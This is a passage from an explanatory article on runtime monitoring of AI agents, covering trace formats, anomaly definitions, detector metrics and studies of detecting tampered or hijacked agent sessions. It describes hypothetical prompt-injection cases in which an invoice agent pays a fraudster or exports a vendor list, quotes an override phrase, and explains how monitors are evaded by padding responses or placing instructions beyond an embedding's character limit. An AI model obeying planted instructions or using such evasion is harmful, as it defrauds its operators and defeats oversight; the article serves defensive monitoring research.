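# Runtime monitoring of AI agents: detecting anomalies in tool use, delegation and resource consumption

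## What a monitor records and what it calls an anomaly

Runtime monitoring of AI agents means checking what an agent does, while it works or soon afterwards, for signs that something has gone wrong. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools in a loop and reading their results. These tools include mail clients, databases, payment services and the command line. Each call can leave a record, and a monitor is a program that reads these records and raises alarms. Many monitors detect anomalies by comparing new behaviour with a baseline, usually the agent's own past behaviour, and flagging whatever differs.

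Banks have long screened card payments in this way, and security teams do the same with logins. A well-known weakness of the method, which also applies to agents, is that unusual and harmful behaviour overlap only partly. How much they overlap depends heavily on what the records contain.

### The agent's loop and its tool calls

A hypothetical agent pays invoices for a mid-sized company. A clerk asks it to deal with an emailed invoice. The software around the model sends it this request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured request to search the mailbox. The software runs the search and appends the result to the conversation, which the model reads before requesting the next call. The loop ends when the model answers that the task is done. One run, from the clerk's request to the end, is a session. This agent's sessions take about eight calls. It searches the mailbox,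 reads the attachment, looks up the vendor, fetches the purchase order, checks whether the invoice has already been paid, creates the payment, posts a ledger entry and emails the clerk a confirmation.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, put the loop into a formula. Before step t the agent has a history h_t = (a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}), where each a is an action, usually a tool call, and each o is the observation that came back. The next action is

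a_t = π(h_t, G, T),

with G for the goal, T for the available tools and π for the agent's policy, meaning whatever the model does to turn a history into a next step.

Observations are the sensitive part for security because they affect what the agent does next. If an agent reads an attachment in its second call, a stranger who wrote that attachment has some influence over the third. Planting instructions in such text is usually called prompt injection. Liu and colleagues identify two entry points for abnormal behaviour, the user's instructions and the tools' responses, and point out that a response can mislead an agent without anyone intending it. For example, a medical triage tool that maps "cough" to the psychiatry department misdirects the agent even though no attacker is involved.

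A tool call has a tool name, arguments and a response. Many agents now exchange these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced by Anthropic. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes the host, the application that contains the agent, from the servers, the programs that offer tools. The host runs one client for each server. The client requests a list of the server's tools and receives each tool's name, description and input schema. The model then picks a tool, and the client sends the call. In the overview's example, the call names the tool `weather_current` and specifies San Francisco and imperial units, and the response is a line of text with the temperature, wind and humidity. A server can run on the same machine as the agent and communicate over standard input and output, or run elsewhere and communicate over HTTP.

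Several details of the Model Context Protocol's tools specification affect how a monitor can count calls. A server's list of tools may change over time and may depend on the permissions that come with the request. Tool names are unique only within one server, so if two servers each offer a tool named `search`, a monitor that counts by name alone will count calls to both as calls to one tool. A malformed request produces a protocol error, but a tool that runs and fails returns an ordinary result with an error flag, so a monitor that counts only protocol errors will miss these failures.

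The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol removed the protocol's own session identifier, so each request now travels independently and any copy of a server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026, release post). The old identifier linked one client's requests to one server. That is narrower than a session in the sense of one run on one task, but it gave monitors a ready-made key for grouping calls. The release also requires HTTP requests to carry the method and the tool's name in headers, so a gateway can count and limit calls by tool without opening the message body. Servers reject requests whose headers and body disagree, which stops a client from naming one tool in the header and calling another (Model Context Protocol, 2026, release candidate post). The release candidate post also specifies the names of the fields in which a request can carry a trace identifier, so monitors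 can still group calls into a session if the client sends that identifier. Otherwise, the monitor has to infer the grouping from the client's name and the time, or from a handle, such as a shopping-basket number, that the model passes from one call to the next.

Agents also delegate, which means handing a subtask, often with permissions, to another agent. For example, the invoice agent might ask a second agent to check whether a new vendor is a registered company. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one protocol for delegation, Agent-to-Agent (A2A), in which each agent has a card that lists its capabilities and a client agent uses the cards to manage the work.

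### What a trace holds

A trace is the time-ordered record of a session's model calls, tool calls, responses, durations and token counts. Tokens are the word fragments that providers use to measure and charge for text. The most common trace format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report on their operation. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a set of named attributes. Spans can be nested, so the span for the invoice agent's whole run contains a span for each model call and tool call, and the resulting tree shows which operation started which.

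For a tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require only the kind of operation and, if it failed, a class of error such as a timeout. They recommend the tool's name and, where available, an identifier for the call and the tool's description. The arguments are "opt-in", which means the instrumentation leaves them out unless someone switches them on. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the span for an agent's run carries the agent's name and version and an identifier for the conversation when these exist. The conventions also recommend counts of input and output tokens, with separate counts for tokens the provider reads from a cache. The text of the chat history is also opt-in.

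Default traces thus give a monitor names, counts, durations and errors, but no account numbers, mail addresses or file contents. This default is reasonable because tool-call arguments often contain private data. For the invoice agent, though, the standard record of a payment shows that it took place and how long it took, but not who received the money.

Delegation shows up in a trace only if developers follow a convention about which agent records it. The observability company Honeycomb advises that the calling agent record the span for the handover, and that the called agent then record its own model and tool calls under a distinct name. If both agents report under one name, the handover looks like part of a longer run by a single agent.

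The format is also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved these conventions into a separate repository in June 2026, and that as of 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. OpenTelemetry asks that existing instrumentation keep emitting its old version of the conventions by default. Two agents in one company can therefore report the same event under different attribute names, and an upgrade can change an agent's records even when its behaviour stays the same.

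### Where the monitor sits

A monitor can run inside the agent's own software, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, in the operating system, or on top of the log store.

The agent's own software has access to the most information. It holds the user's request, the developer's instructions, any reasoning the model writes out, the token counts, and each tool call before it is sent, so it can also block a call. A company that runs an open model on its own hardware can record more. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) suggests recording the model's internal states and the probabilities it gave to each token, as well as checkpoints from which to restore an earlier state. However, developers have to add the recording code, and OpenTelemetry encourages them to instrument by hand any tool call that the automatic instrumentation misses. The recording code also shares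 an environment with the agent, so an agent with enough permissions could in principle alter it. Some of the recorded data is the model's own output, which Wang and colleagues warn can contain the very errors a monitor is looking for. For example, the model's stated reason for a payment may be false.

A gateway is a program that all calls to remote tools pass through. It records their names, arguments, responses, order and timing, and it can refuse a call. The conversation between user and model does not pass through it. Liu and colleagues chose this position for their detector because the people who run a monitor often cannot obtain an agent's prompts or reasoning, which may be confidential. The gateway therefore has no direct information about the task. For example, it might record sixty calls but not the clerk's message explaining that it is the end of the month. Calls to tools that run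 as local processes also bypass the gateway unless someone routes them through it.

The operating system records processes, file accesses and network connections, whether or not they belong to a tool call. These records matter most for agents with a command line. If such an agent writes a script and runs it, the gateway may record one call containing the script's filename, while the operating system records every file the script opened and every address it contacted. But the operating system's records don't show what these actions mean. A connection to the company's bank looks the same in them whether the payment is right or wrong, and encryption hides the content.

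A log store collects what the other positions send it. Here an analyst can compare thousands of sessions across agents and months, which a monitor inside one agent cannot do. Wang and colleagues compare seventeen products of this kind. The store contains only what someone chose to send, and operators often keep just a sample of traces to save money. Records also tend to arrive late, and Wang and colleagues tested how much the timing of a response matters. They built 32 small tasks in areas such as order processing and incident recovery, ran each three times, and in the faulty runs deliberately altered one of the agent's decisions, for example so that it updated the wrong customer's order. Without any intervention, 25 percent of the runs ended in the correct state and 50 percent avoided unsafe operations. Repair after the end of the run raised the share with a correct final state to 99 percent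 but left the share of safe runs at 50 percent, because a corrected order's permanent audit record still shows the wrong change. When a detector could interrupt the run midway, the share of safe runs rose to 87.5 percent. The faults were planted and the workflows small, so the exact figures may not transfer, but late repair surely leaves some harm in place elsewhere too, and that harm would be worse for a bank transfer than for an order record.

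### Four sessions

Four sessions of the invoice agent show that the same record can relate to harm in different ways. In session A, the agent pays one invoice in the usual eight calls. Session B falls on the last working day of the month, when the clerk hands over about ten invoices at once, and the agent pays them all correctly in 60 calls.

In session C, a fraudster has mailed a forged invoice that names a real vendor but lists the fraudster's bank account. The agent makes the usual eight calls in the usual order and pays the wrong account. In session D, an attachment contains a hidden instruction to send out the company's vendor list. The agent pays the invoice and then follows the instruction, using a tool named `export_vendors` that the company added the week before.

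| Session | Calls | What differs from past sessions | Harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: ordinary run | 8 | Nothing of note | No |
| B: month-end batch | 60 | Number of calls, duration, tokens | No |
| C: payment to a wrong account | 8 | One account number in one argument | Yes |
| D: export of the vendor list | 9 | One call to a tool with no history | Yes |

### Anomaly, attack, failure, violation

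An anomaly is behaviour that differs from a stated baseline in the recorded features, whether or not it is harmful. A feature is any quantity that software computes from a trace, such as calls per minute. Whether a session is an anomaly therefore depends on both the baseline and the features. Session B is an anomaly compared with all of the agent's past sessions but may be normal compared with its past month-ends. Session C is an anomaly if the features include the account number along with the vendor's name, but not if they include only tool names and counts.

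Some of the literature uses "anomaly" differently. Wang and colleagues define anomalies in agent systems as events before, during or after execution that disrupt a task or prevent its effective completion. This definition suits engineers who want to find and repair faults, but it makes every anomaly a failure by definition, so one can no longer ask whether unusual behaviour is a good sign of trouble. It is clearer to use "anomaly" only for deviation and other words for its possible causes.

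An attack is someone's deliberate attempt to make the agent act against the interests of the people it works for. Sessions C and D both contain one. A task failure is a wrong or missing result, whatever the cause. For example, an agent that misreads a scanned figure and pays 1,700 euros instead of 1,100 has failed without being attacked. A policy violation is an act that breaks a rule someone has set. Wang and colleagues count unauthorised tool calls, actions beyond an agent's assigned privileges and misuse of delegated credentials as policy violations. They stress that malicious input can induce these acts even when the agent is not malfunctioning.

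All of these can occur without an anomaly. Suppose that company rules require a second signature on payments above 10,000 euros and that the agent has ignored the rule since its first day. Each large payment violates the rule but matches the baseline, because the baseline contains many such violations. An anomaly can also occur without any of these, as when the agent processes its first invoice in a new currency.

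Two cases from Wang and colleagues show how conventional monitoring can miss a failure. In one, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but to keep the old one until a new slot is certain. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot, yet every call returns a success code. In the other, an expenses agent classifies a "sightseeing tour" as a conference activity and reimburses it, and the trace shows the normal path from receipt to payment. Wang and colleagues use both cases to argue that traditional logs and traces are inadequate for agents. They are right about status codes, but a detector that checks the order of tool names might catch the premature cancellation from default traces. The sightseeing error appears only in the text, so only a monitor with access to the text could find it.

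### Single calls, contexts and groups

The 2009 survey *Anomaly Detection*, by Varun Chandola, Arindam Banerjee and Vipin Kumar, sorts anomalies into point, contextual and collective ones, and this scheme fits agents well.

A point anomaly is a single item that is unusual by itself. For an agent that has never paid more than 20,000 euros, a payment of 900,000 euros would be a point anomaly. The call to `export_vendors` in session D is also one, in the simple sense that no earlier session contains that name.

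A contextual anomaly is unusual only under certain conditions. The standard example is a temperature that would be normal in winter but strange in summer. To find one, a detector needs to separate the features that describe the context from those that describe the behaviour. In session B, the context is the date and the behaviour is the number of calls. Sixty calls fit the pattern on the 30th but not on the 12th. The same approach works for session C if the monitor records arguments. An unfamiliar account number is generally unremarkable, since new vendors appear every week, but it is unusual for a vendor whose payments have gone to another account for six years.

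A collective anomaly is a group of items that are unusual together, though each is unremarkable alone. Suppose the invoice agent looks up forty vendors in alphabetical order and makes no payment. It looks up vendors in every session, so no single call stands out, but together the forty calls slowly copy the vendor list. The premature cancellation above is also a collective anomaly, since both calls are routine and only their order is wrong.

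The type of anomaly depends on what one treats as a single item, and much of monitor design consists of choices like this. If each row of data is one call, the forty lookups are a collective anomaly, and a detector that scores calls one at a time will flag none of them. If each row is a whole session with a column for the number of lookups, the session is a point anomaly because its value in that column is extreme.

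### Signatures, specifications and baselines

Anomaly detection is one of several ways to decide that a record deserves an alarm. Another is to match the record against signatures, which describe known attacks, such as a tool response that contains a phrase like "disregard prior commands". Signature matching takes few resources, and each match shows why the alarm was raised, but it tends to miss attacks that nobody has catalogued, including old ones in new wording.

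A specification is a written statement of permitted behaviour. "Pay only accounts in the vendor register" is a specification, and enforcing it would stop session C however ordinary the calls look, so long as the register is correct. A specification applies equally to rare and common events. Liu and colleagues object that comprehensive rules take extensive manual work and still leave gaps that attacks can get through. Anyone writing rules for an agent with fifty tools and free-form requests has a great many situations to foresee.

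Dorothy Denning's paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) set out the alternative for computer systems in general. Her model builds statistical profiles of how each subject (such as a user) normally acts on each object (such as a file or program) and reports departures from the profile. It rests on the hypothesis that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves abnormal use of the system. If that is true, a detector needs no prior knowledge of the weakness or the attack. Her audit records had six fields: subject, action, object, exception condition, resource usage and time. An OpenTelemetry trace of a tool call fills the same fields almost one for one, with the agent's name, the operation, the tool's name, the error class, the duration or token count, and the timestamps. Agents may be harder to profile than Denning's users, who had jobs and habits, because an agent takes on whatever task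 arrives next.

In practice the approaches overlap. TraceAegis, a detector built by Liu and colleagues, learns the order of tool calls from past normal traces. It allows tools at the same level to be called in any order, since a patient with an injured ankle and low mood can go to orthopaedics or psychiatry first. It then derives conditions on the content of the calls, such as that a patient with foot pain should not be sent to the ear, nose and throat department. A trace that breaks either the structure or the conditions is abnormal. These rules resemble a specification, but they come from observed behaviour, so like any baseline they depend on which traces were sampled.

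### The argument for anomaly monitoring

Denning's hypothesis is only part of what a company needs before it can rely on such a monitor. The whole argument has three premises:

1. The agent's normal behaviour is stable enough to learn.
2. Harm changes the recorded features.
3. Harmless deviations are few enough for people to review.

If all of these hold, a detector can learn the baseline, harmful sessions will tend to fall outside it, and the staff who read the alarms will find the harmful sessions among them.

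A detector gives each session x a score s(x), higher for stranger sessions, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. The first premise requires that future harmless sessions resemble the ones the detector learned from, so that a threshold chosen on last month's data still gives about the same rate of false alarms. New tools, new tasks and new versions of the model can all break this premise. The second premise requires that s(x) exceed τ for most harmful sessions. This depends on the features at least as much as on the detector, since no detector can respond to a difference that the record leaves out. The third premise concerns the number of false alarms. If an agent runs 500 harmless sessions a day and 2 percent of them exceed the threshold, someone has ten false alarms to read each day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long each one takes and what other work that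 person has.

Changes that make one premise more likely to hold can make another less likely. Adding features gives harm more ways to show up, which supports the second premise, but it also gives harmless sessions more ways to differ from past ones, which weakens the first and third. Raising τ reduces false alarms but lets more harmful sessions through. The premises also depend on the particular agent, records and staff, so evidence for them in one deployment is only limited evidence for them in the next.

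### How to measure a detector

To test a detector, researchers run it on sessions whose true status they know and count the outcomes. Suppose that a test set has 1,000 sessions, of which 100 are bad:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of bad sessions that the detector flags (here 80 of 100, or 80 percent). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions it flags (45 of 900, or 5 percent). Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are bad (80 of 125, or 64 percent).

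The person reading the alarms notices precision most, because it is the share of alarms that are correct. It is also the figure least likely to stay the same between a test set and real use, because it falls as bad sessions become rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate don't change.

These figures all describe a detector at one threshold, while the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes its performance across all thresholds. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two bad sessions score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the bad session scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5. The AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors,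 but it includes thresholds at which a third of all harmless sessions would set off an alarm and no company would keep the monitor switched on.

All of these numbers come from small test sets, which limits what can be concluded from them. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues with planted faults, the detector flagged all 72 faulty runs and none of the 24 clean ones, which gives 100 percent recall, a false-positive rate of zero and perfect precision. Three quarters of the runs were faulty, a proportion unlikely in a working system. The 24 clean runs are also too few to estimate the false-positive rate well. Even if the runs were independent, which is doubtful when each task appears three times, a detector that wrongly flags 12 percent of clean runs would raise no false alarms in 24 of them about one time in twenty.

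## Features: what can be measured in a tool call

Most detectors work on rows of numbers computed from a trace, not on the trace itself. The choice of these numbers affects whether harm changes the recorded features, which is the second premise of the argument for anomaly monitoring.

### From a trace to a row of numbers

Counts are the simplest features. A monitor can give every known tool a column and enter how often the session called it. An ordinary session of the invoice agent then becomes a row with eight ones, and zeros for the tools it did not use. Other counts, such as the number of calls or of distinct tools, leave out the tools' names. The lengths of arguments and responses, the durations of calls and the gaps between them are just as easy to compute. All of these are metadata features, meaning they exclude the text of arguments and responses.

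In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) built one detector from ten metadata features that do not identify any particular tool. They are the number of calls, the number of distinct tools, the ratio between the two, the number of immediate repeats, the number and share of calls whose tool name contains a word such as "send" or "delete", and the maximum and mean of both the argument count and the response length. The keywords are a guess at which tools change something, and they found only 44 percent of what an AI assistant had marked as doing so.

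A monitor can also record whether data passes from one call to the next. *MCPShield* (Zavrak, 2026) links two calls if the later call's arguments contain either the first 50 characters of the earlier response or any of its first five words that is longer than four characters. This rule would link a vendor lookup to a payment call that contains an identifier from the start of the lookup's response. It would miss an account number copied from the bottom of an attachment.

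Content features come from the text itself, usually as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for similar texts. Zavrak gives a small general-purpose model the first 512 characters of each call's arguments and the first 512 of its response. The model turns each text into 384 numbers, or 768 per call. Sessions differ in length, but most classifiers need a fixed number of columns, so Zavrak pools the calls by taking the mean and the maximum of each number over the whole session. This gives 1,536 numbers per session.

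### The four sessions as numbers

The table below shows six metadata features and, in the last row, one content feature for each of the invoice agent's four sessions. The lengths and durations are invented.

| Feature | A: ordinary run | B: month-end batch | C: wrong account | D: vendor export |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls | 8 | 60 | 8 | 9 |
| Distinct tools | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Payments | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
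| Calls to tools with no history | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean response length (characters) | 900 | 950 | 890 | 930 |
| Duration (seconds) | 40 | 310 | 42 | 46 |
| Payments to an account new for that vendor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Seconds and characters are not comparable, so many detectors first rescale each column to

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ is the column's mean over past sessions and σ its standard deviation. Suppose that past sessions had 8 calls on average with a standard deviation of 1, responses of 900 characters with a standard deviation of 120, and durations of 41 seconds with a standard deviation of 5. Session B then lies 52 standard deviations above the mean in its number of calls. Session C lies 0.2 above the mean in duration and 0.08 below it in response length, and session A deviates about as much. A detector that ranks sessions by their distance from the mean would put the harmless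 batch at the top and leave the fraud among the ordinary runs.

Session D's number of calls is one standard deviation above the mean, which is common. Its call to a new tool should stand out, but that column was zero in every past session, so σ is zero and the formula divides by zero. The detector's builder has to replace σ with a small number, and that number determines how unusual a first call to a new tool appears. If the detector has columns only for known tools, the row leaves out the call to `export_vendors`.

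Only the last feature separates C from A. Computing it requires the account number, which default traces omit, and a payment history for each vendor. The feature would also equal one whenever a vendor really changes banks.

### Metadata against content on tampered calls

Zavrak compared the two kinds of feature on several thousand recorded sessions from *RAS-Eval* (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025), a benchmark built around 80 tasks, such as checking a calendar for appointments. The 605 benign sessions come from eight language models that worked on the tasks undisturbed. The 3,797 attacked sessions all involve one model, GLM-4-Flash. The benchmark's software attacks a session by overwriting the arguments of a call, its response or, in about 82 percent of attacks, both. A session counts as attacked if a call was tampered with, even if no harm resulted. In Fu and colleagues' own runs, the attacks succeeded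 73 percent of the time on average.

Zavrak turned each session into a graph. Each call is a node, and edges connect consecutive calls as well as calls that share data under the rule above. Each node starts with a vector of features. A graph neural network updates this vector twice, each time mixing in the vectors of neighbouring nodes, and then summarises the session as

z_G = mean(h_1, …, h_n) ‖ max(h_1, …, h_n),

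where h_i is the final vector of call i and ‖ places the two lists end to end. A small classifier converts z_G into a score.

In the metadata version, a call's vector contains the response length, a hash of the arguments, and a one in the column for the tool used. A hash is a number computed from a text by a fixed formula. Identical arguments give the same hash but similar ones give unrelated hashes, so this feature can help a model recognise exact repeats but little else. The content version uses the 768 numbers of the embedding.

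For the main test, Zavrak split the tasks into 70 percent for training, 10 percent for tuning and 20 percent for testing, so no test task appeared in training. The table shows means and standard deviations over three random seeds.

| Model | Features | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graph network (GraphSAGE) | Metadata | 0.640 ± 0.106 |
| Graph network (GraphSAGE) | Content | 0.917 ± 0.018 |
| Neural network without the graph | Content | 0.896 ± 0.010 |
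| Logistic regression | Content, pooled | 0.917 ± 0.022 |
| XGBoost | Content, pooled | 0.975 ± 0.005 |

XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Even without the graph, it flagged 92.7 percent of the attacked sessions and 7.1 percent of the benign ones. Logistic regression, which computes little more than a weighted sum, performed as well as the graph network. Most of the information that distinguishes attacked sessions from benign ones is evidently in the text of the calls, and the graph adds little.

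The low metadata score is less conclusive. With a standard deviation of 0.106 over three seeds, the score could be anywhere from near chance to about 0.75. The features also omit durations and represent arguments only as a hash. The metadata scores come from graph networks, and the tree ensembles that did best on content received no metadata, so the results don't establish Zavrak's conclusion that metadata fails regardless of architecture.

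Metadata did better on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions in which planted instructions take over some of the agents. Abbasi and colleagues tested their ten features on it and reached an AUROC of 0.830 with logistic regression. A plausible reason is that a hijacked agent makes calls it would otherwise not have made, as in session D, whereas RAS-Eval's attacks mostly change values inside calls that belong to the task, as in session C. However, some of the 0.830 is probably an artefact, because the feature with the largest weight was mean response length, and attacked sessions had short responses even at their harmless steps. Abbasi and colleagues take this as a sign that the length difference comes from the program that generated the data.

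### Why a random split inflates the metadata score

Many studies split their sessions at random, so that sessions of the same task end up in both training and test data. When Zavrak did this, the AUROC with metadata rose from 0.640 to 0.898, and with content from 0.891 to 0.992. (This comparison uses GAT, a relative of GraphSAGE. Zavrak gives the same 0.640 for both.)

Zavrak's explanation is that different tasks use different tools, so a model can learn to recognise tasks by their tool names. Recognising the task may help so much because of how Fu and colleagues constructed the attacks. They prepared one input attack and one output attack for each tool and then combined them. A task with n tools has 2n possible alterations, each present or absent, so it can have up to 2^(2n) − 1 attacked versions, which is 3 for one tool and 63 for three. The number of benign sessions per task stays at about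 eight, one for each language model. A session from a three-tool task is therefore very likely attacked, and a model can predict this from the tool names without having learned anything about attacks.

Metadata can be enough to identify an agent's task. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) describes a test with 200 artificial workflows of five kinds, run over the Model Context Protocol. Using only the volume, timing and sequence of messages, a classifier identified the kind of workflow with a score of 0.99, compared with 0.20 for chance. The workflows were cleaner than real traffic because each kind followed a fixed sequence of tools. Even when metadata identifies the task almost perfectly, it can be a poor indicator of whether anyone has tampered with the work.

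The inflation disappears when tool names do not reveal the task. In AgentDrift, all tasks in a domain such as banking or email share one set of tools. Abbasi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on tool counts alone and got an AUROC of 0.777 with the standard split and 0.788 on tasks absent from training.

Still, part of the higher score on RAS-Eval may be legitimate. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the share of runs in which the agent left out a required tool rose from 25 percent without attacks to 76 percent with them, although some of the rise may be because the attacked runs lean towards tasks with many tools. A detector can flag a missing call only if its training data shows which calls the task normally involves, and a split by task leaves the test tasks out of that data. The invoice agent does the same few tasks every day, so its monitor could be trained on them. For such an agent,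 the score after a split by task may understate how well the detector would perform, but the random split still overstates it because of the uneven mix of attacked and benign sessions.

### Where the text helps less

The content score of 0.917 averages over attacks that differ greatly in difficulty. Zavrak reports recall by attack type for one of the three seeds. GraphSAGE flagged 86.9 percent of the sessions with altered arguments and responses, 81.8 percent of those with altered responses only, and 36.8 percent of those with altered arguments only. In the last group, it caught 21 of 57 sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 50 percent.

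Zavrak attributes the drop to the small size of the change. Replacing one file path or document number with another moves the embedding of the arguments only slightly, often within the range of normal variation. This makes session C hard to detect, because its payment call differs from a correct one only in the account number. A general-purpose embedding represents roughly what a text is about, and both calls are about paying an invoice. The comparison in the last row of the table of sessions works better because it checks a specific field. Pooling weakens the signal further, since in a session of sixty calls, the mean moves by only a sixtieth of the change in any one call's embedding.

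Zavrak's results were also clearly worse on a second benchmark, *ATBench* (2026), with 502 benign and 497 attacked sessions and 2,084 tools. Its tool pool combines tools from earlier collections with simulated ones. GraphSAGE with content features reached an AUROC of 0.762, and the best classifier, a random forest, reached 0.784. The random forest flagged 61 percent of the attacked sessions and 21 percent of the benign ones. Zavrak cites short sessions, with a median of two to three calls, and subtler attacks as reasons for the weaker results.

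The labels may also matter. According to *AgentDoG* (2026), an ATBench session counts as unsafe if any unsafe behaviour is observable at any point. The RAS-Eval label instead records that software inserted foreign text. An embedding can pick up foreign text fairly directly, but whether an action is unsafe often depends on what the user wanted.

Foreign text is even easier to detect when it is always the same. Fu and colleagues wrote 58 groups of attack templates for 29 tools and reused them across the 80 tasks. Splitting the data by task probably leaves the same attack texts in both the training and test sets, so XGBoost's 0.975 may partly reflect training on those texts. Abbasi and colleagues found this problem in other benchmarks. In AgentDojo, a widely used set of injection tests, five fixed strings occur in 99.6 percent of the compromised sessions they examined and in no benign one, and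 searching for these strings gives an AUROC of 0.998. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appears in 74 percent of the benign training sessions and in 5 percent of the attacked ones. Real attackers could use different phrases or include the year.

Zavrak's detector has three further limits. First, its training is supervised, so it needs examples labelled as benign or attacked. In a separate test with GAT, the AUROC fell from 0.944 with all labels to 0.800 with a tenth of them and 0.584 with a hundredth, and pre-training on benign sessions brought no reliable gain. Other detectors score the same features without labels, but somewhat less accurately. Second, all of the RAS-Eval attacks were against GLM-4-Flash, so a classifier might partly recognise that model's writing style. Zavrak showed that metadata does not reveal which model ran a session, but there were too few benign GLM-4-Flash sessions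 to run an attack test within that model alone. Third, the detector scores a session only after its last call, when the invoice agent has already paid the fraudster.

### Sixteen features for silent failures

Metadata looks like a much stronger signal in a study of failures without an attacker. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) computed 16 features from OpenTelemetry traces of whole runs, covering token counts, latencies, the path through agents and tools, prompts and their context, and the versions of models and tools. Most of these are metadata, though the prompt features draw on text. The traces came from a stock market assistant with three agents and a research-writing assistant with nine.

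XGBoost correctly classified 98.0 percent of the stock market traces and 94.8 percent of the research-writing traces. Support vector data description (SVDD), a one-class detector that draws a boundary around normal examples, reached 96.5 and 89.6 percent. More than 60 percent of the traces in each set were anomalous, so labeling every trace anomalous would be right more than 60 percent of the time, but both methods scored well above that.

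Much of this success comes from how Pathak and colleagues labeled the traces. Domain experts wrote down the expected path for each prompt, and a script marked a trace as anomalous if it left that path, if it called any agent or tool more than once, or if a span contained an error. The features include the total number of steps and the number of unique steps, which together nearly determine whether anything was repeated. Such features had the most influence on both detectors, so the detectors learned the labeling rule from features that describe the path. Under the same rule, session B would be labeled anomalous because it calls the payment tool ten times, and session C would be labeled normal.

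An error that a span already records is hardly a silent failure. Pathak and colleagues also list less visible failures, such as answers that leave out requested information, but their labels do not cover these. Among the labelled anomalies in the stock market test, XGBoost missed 13 of 438, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. The missed traces typically followed a short wrong path without repeats or errors. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) similarly notes that omissions barely change the structure of a run because they consist of ordinary text and tool use.

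The detectors also depended on labels. XGBoost requires both normal and anomalous examples. SVDD learns only from normal traces, but in this study the labels determined which traces were normal, and Pathak and colleagues tuned the detectors' settings on a labelled validation set. Someone also had to define the expected path for each of 637 prompts. A handful of expected paths might be enough for the invoice agent, but an agent that accepts arbitrary requests would constantly need new ones.

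### The price of reading content

Zavrak acknowledges that some organisations may have to rely on metadata because they restrict access to the contents of calls. A monitor that stores the invoice agent's arguments and responses creates a second copy of bank details and private correspondence, often in a system that more people can search. Converting the text to embeddings gives limited protection because similar texts have similar embeddings by design. Anyone with the stored embeddings and the same embedding model can check whether a suspected sentence is likely to have been in the original text.

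Metadata can also reveal sensitive information. In *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, message sizes and timing revealed which kind of task an agent was doing, so they may also reveal that a company is paying a settlement or that a patient is booking a certain kind of appointment. Collecting only metadata therefore reduces exposure but doesn't eliminate it. One compromise is to compute a few specific content features at the gateway, such as whether an account is new for a vendor, and store only the results. But an analyst who later receives an alarm then has no text to check it against, and nobody can compute a new feature for old sessions.

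Embeddings need little storage. An embedding of 768 four-byte numbers takes up about three kilobytes, so 500 sessions a day with eight calls each produce about 12 megabytes. The original text can take up far more space if the agent reads long documents. Zavrak identifies computing embeddings as the most resource-intensive step when the detector runs, and suggests reusing the result when an identical call recurs.

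Even if cost and privacy do not matter, an attacker can manipulate the features, because in an injection attack the attacker writes part of the text from which the monitor computes them. With Zavrak's 512-character limit, for example, an attacker could put the instruction after enough harmless text that the embedding would not cover it. Metadata can be manipulated too, because whoever writes a response also sets its length. Abbasi and colleagues appended 1,200 characters to the planted response in each attacked AgentDrift test session. The recall of a logistic regression on tool counts and the ten metadata features fell from 77.1 to 3.3 percent, and the recall of a detector that reads embeddings of each step fell from 79.6 to 53.1 percent. The experiment measured only the detectors' scores, not whether agents would still obey the padded instructions. On AgentDojo, where compromised sessions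 tend to have slightly longer responses, the same padding slightly raised the logistic regression's recall.

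## Isolation forests and other detectors that need no labels

The best classifier in Zavrak's tests learned from thousands of labelled sessions. The company that runs the invoice agent has only months of unlabelled traces, almost all harmless as far as anyone knows, with perhaps not one confirmed attack among them. *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) notes that even with labels, supervised detectors tend to overfit the anomalies in their training data and can fail to detect new kinds.

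Some detectors need no labelled attacks. An unsupervised detector ranks all past sessions, good and bad together, by how unusual they are. A one-class detector learns only from sessions believed to be normal. The isolation forest, which Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced in 2008, is one of the most widely used unsupervised detectors.

### How an isolation forest works

The method relies on a simple fact about random cuts. If one point lies far from all the others, a random cut through the data will probably separate it early. A point in the middle of a crowd usually takes many cuts to separate. An isolation forest therefore doesn't model normal behaviour at all. It builds a large number of random trees, each in the following way:

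1. Draw a random subsample of n sessions.
2. Pick one feature at random.
3. Pick a split value at random between the smallest and largest values of that feature in the current group.
4. Put the sessions below the value in one group and the rest in another.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 in each group until every session is alone or the tree reaches a height limit.

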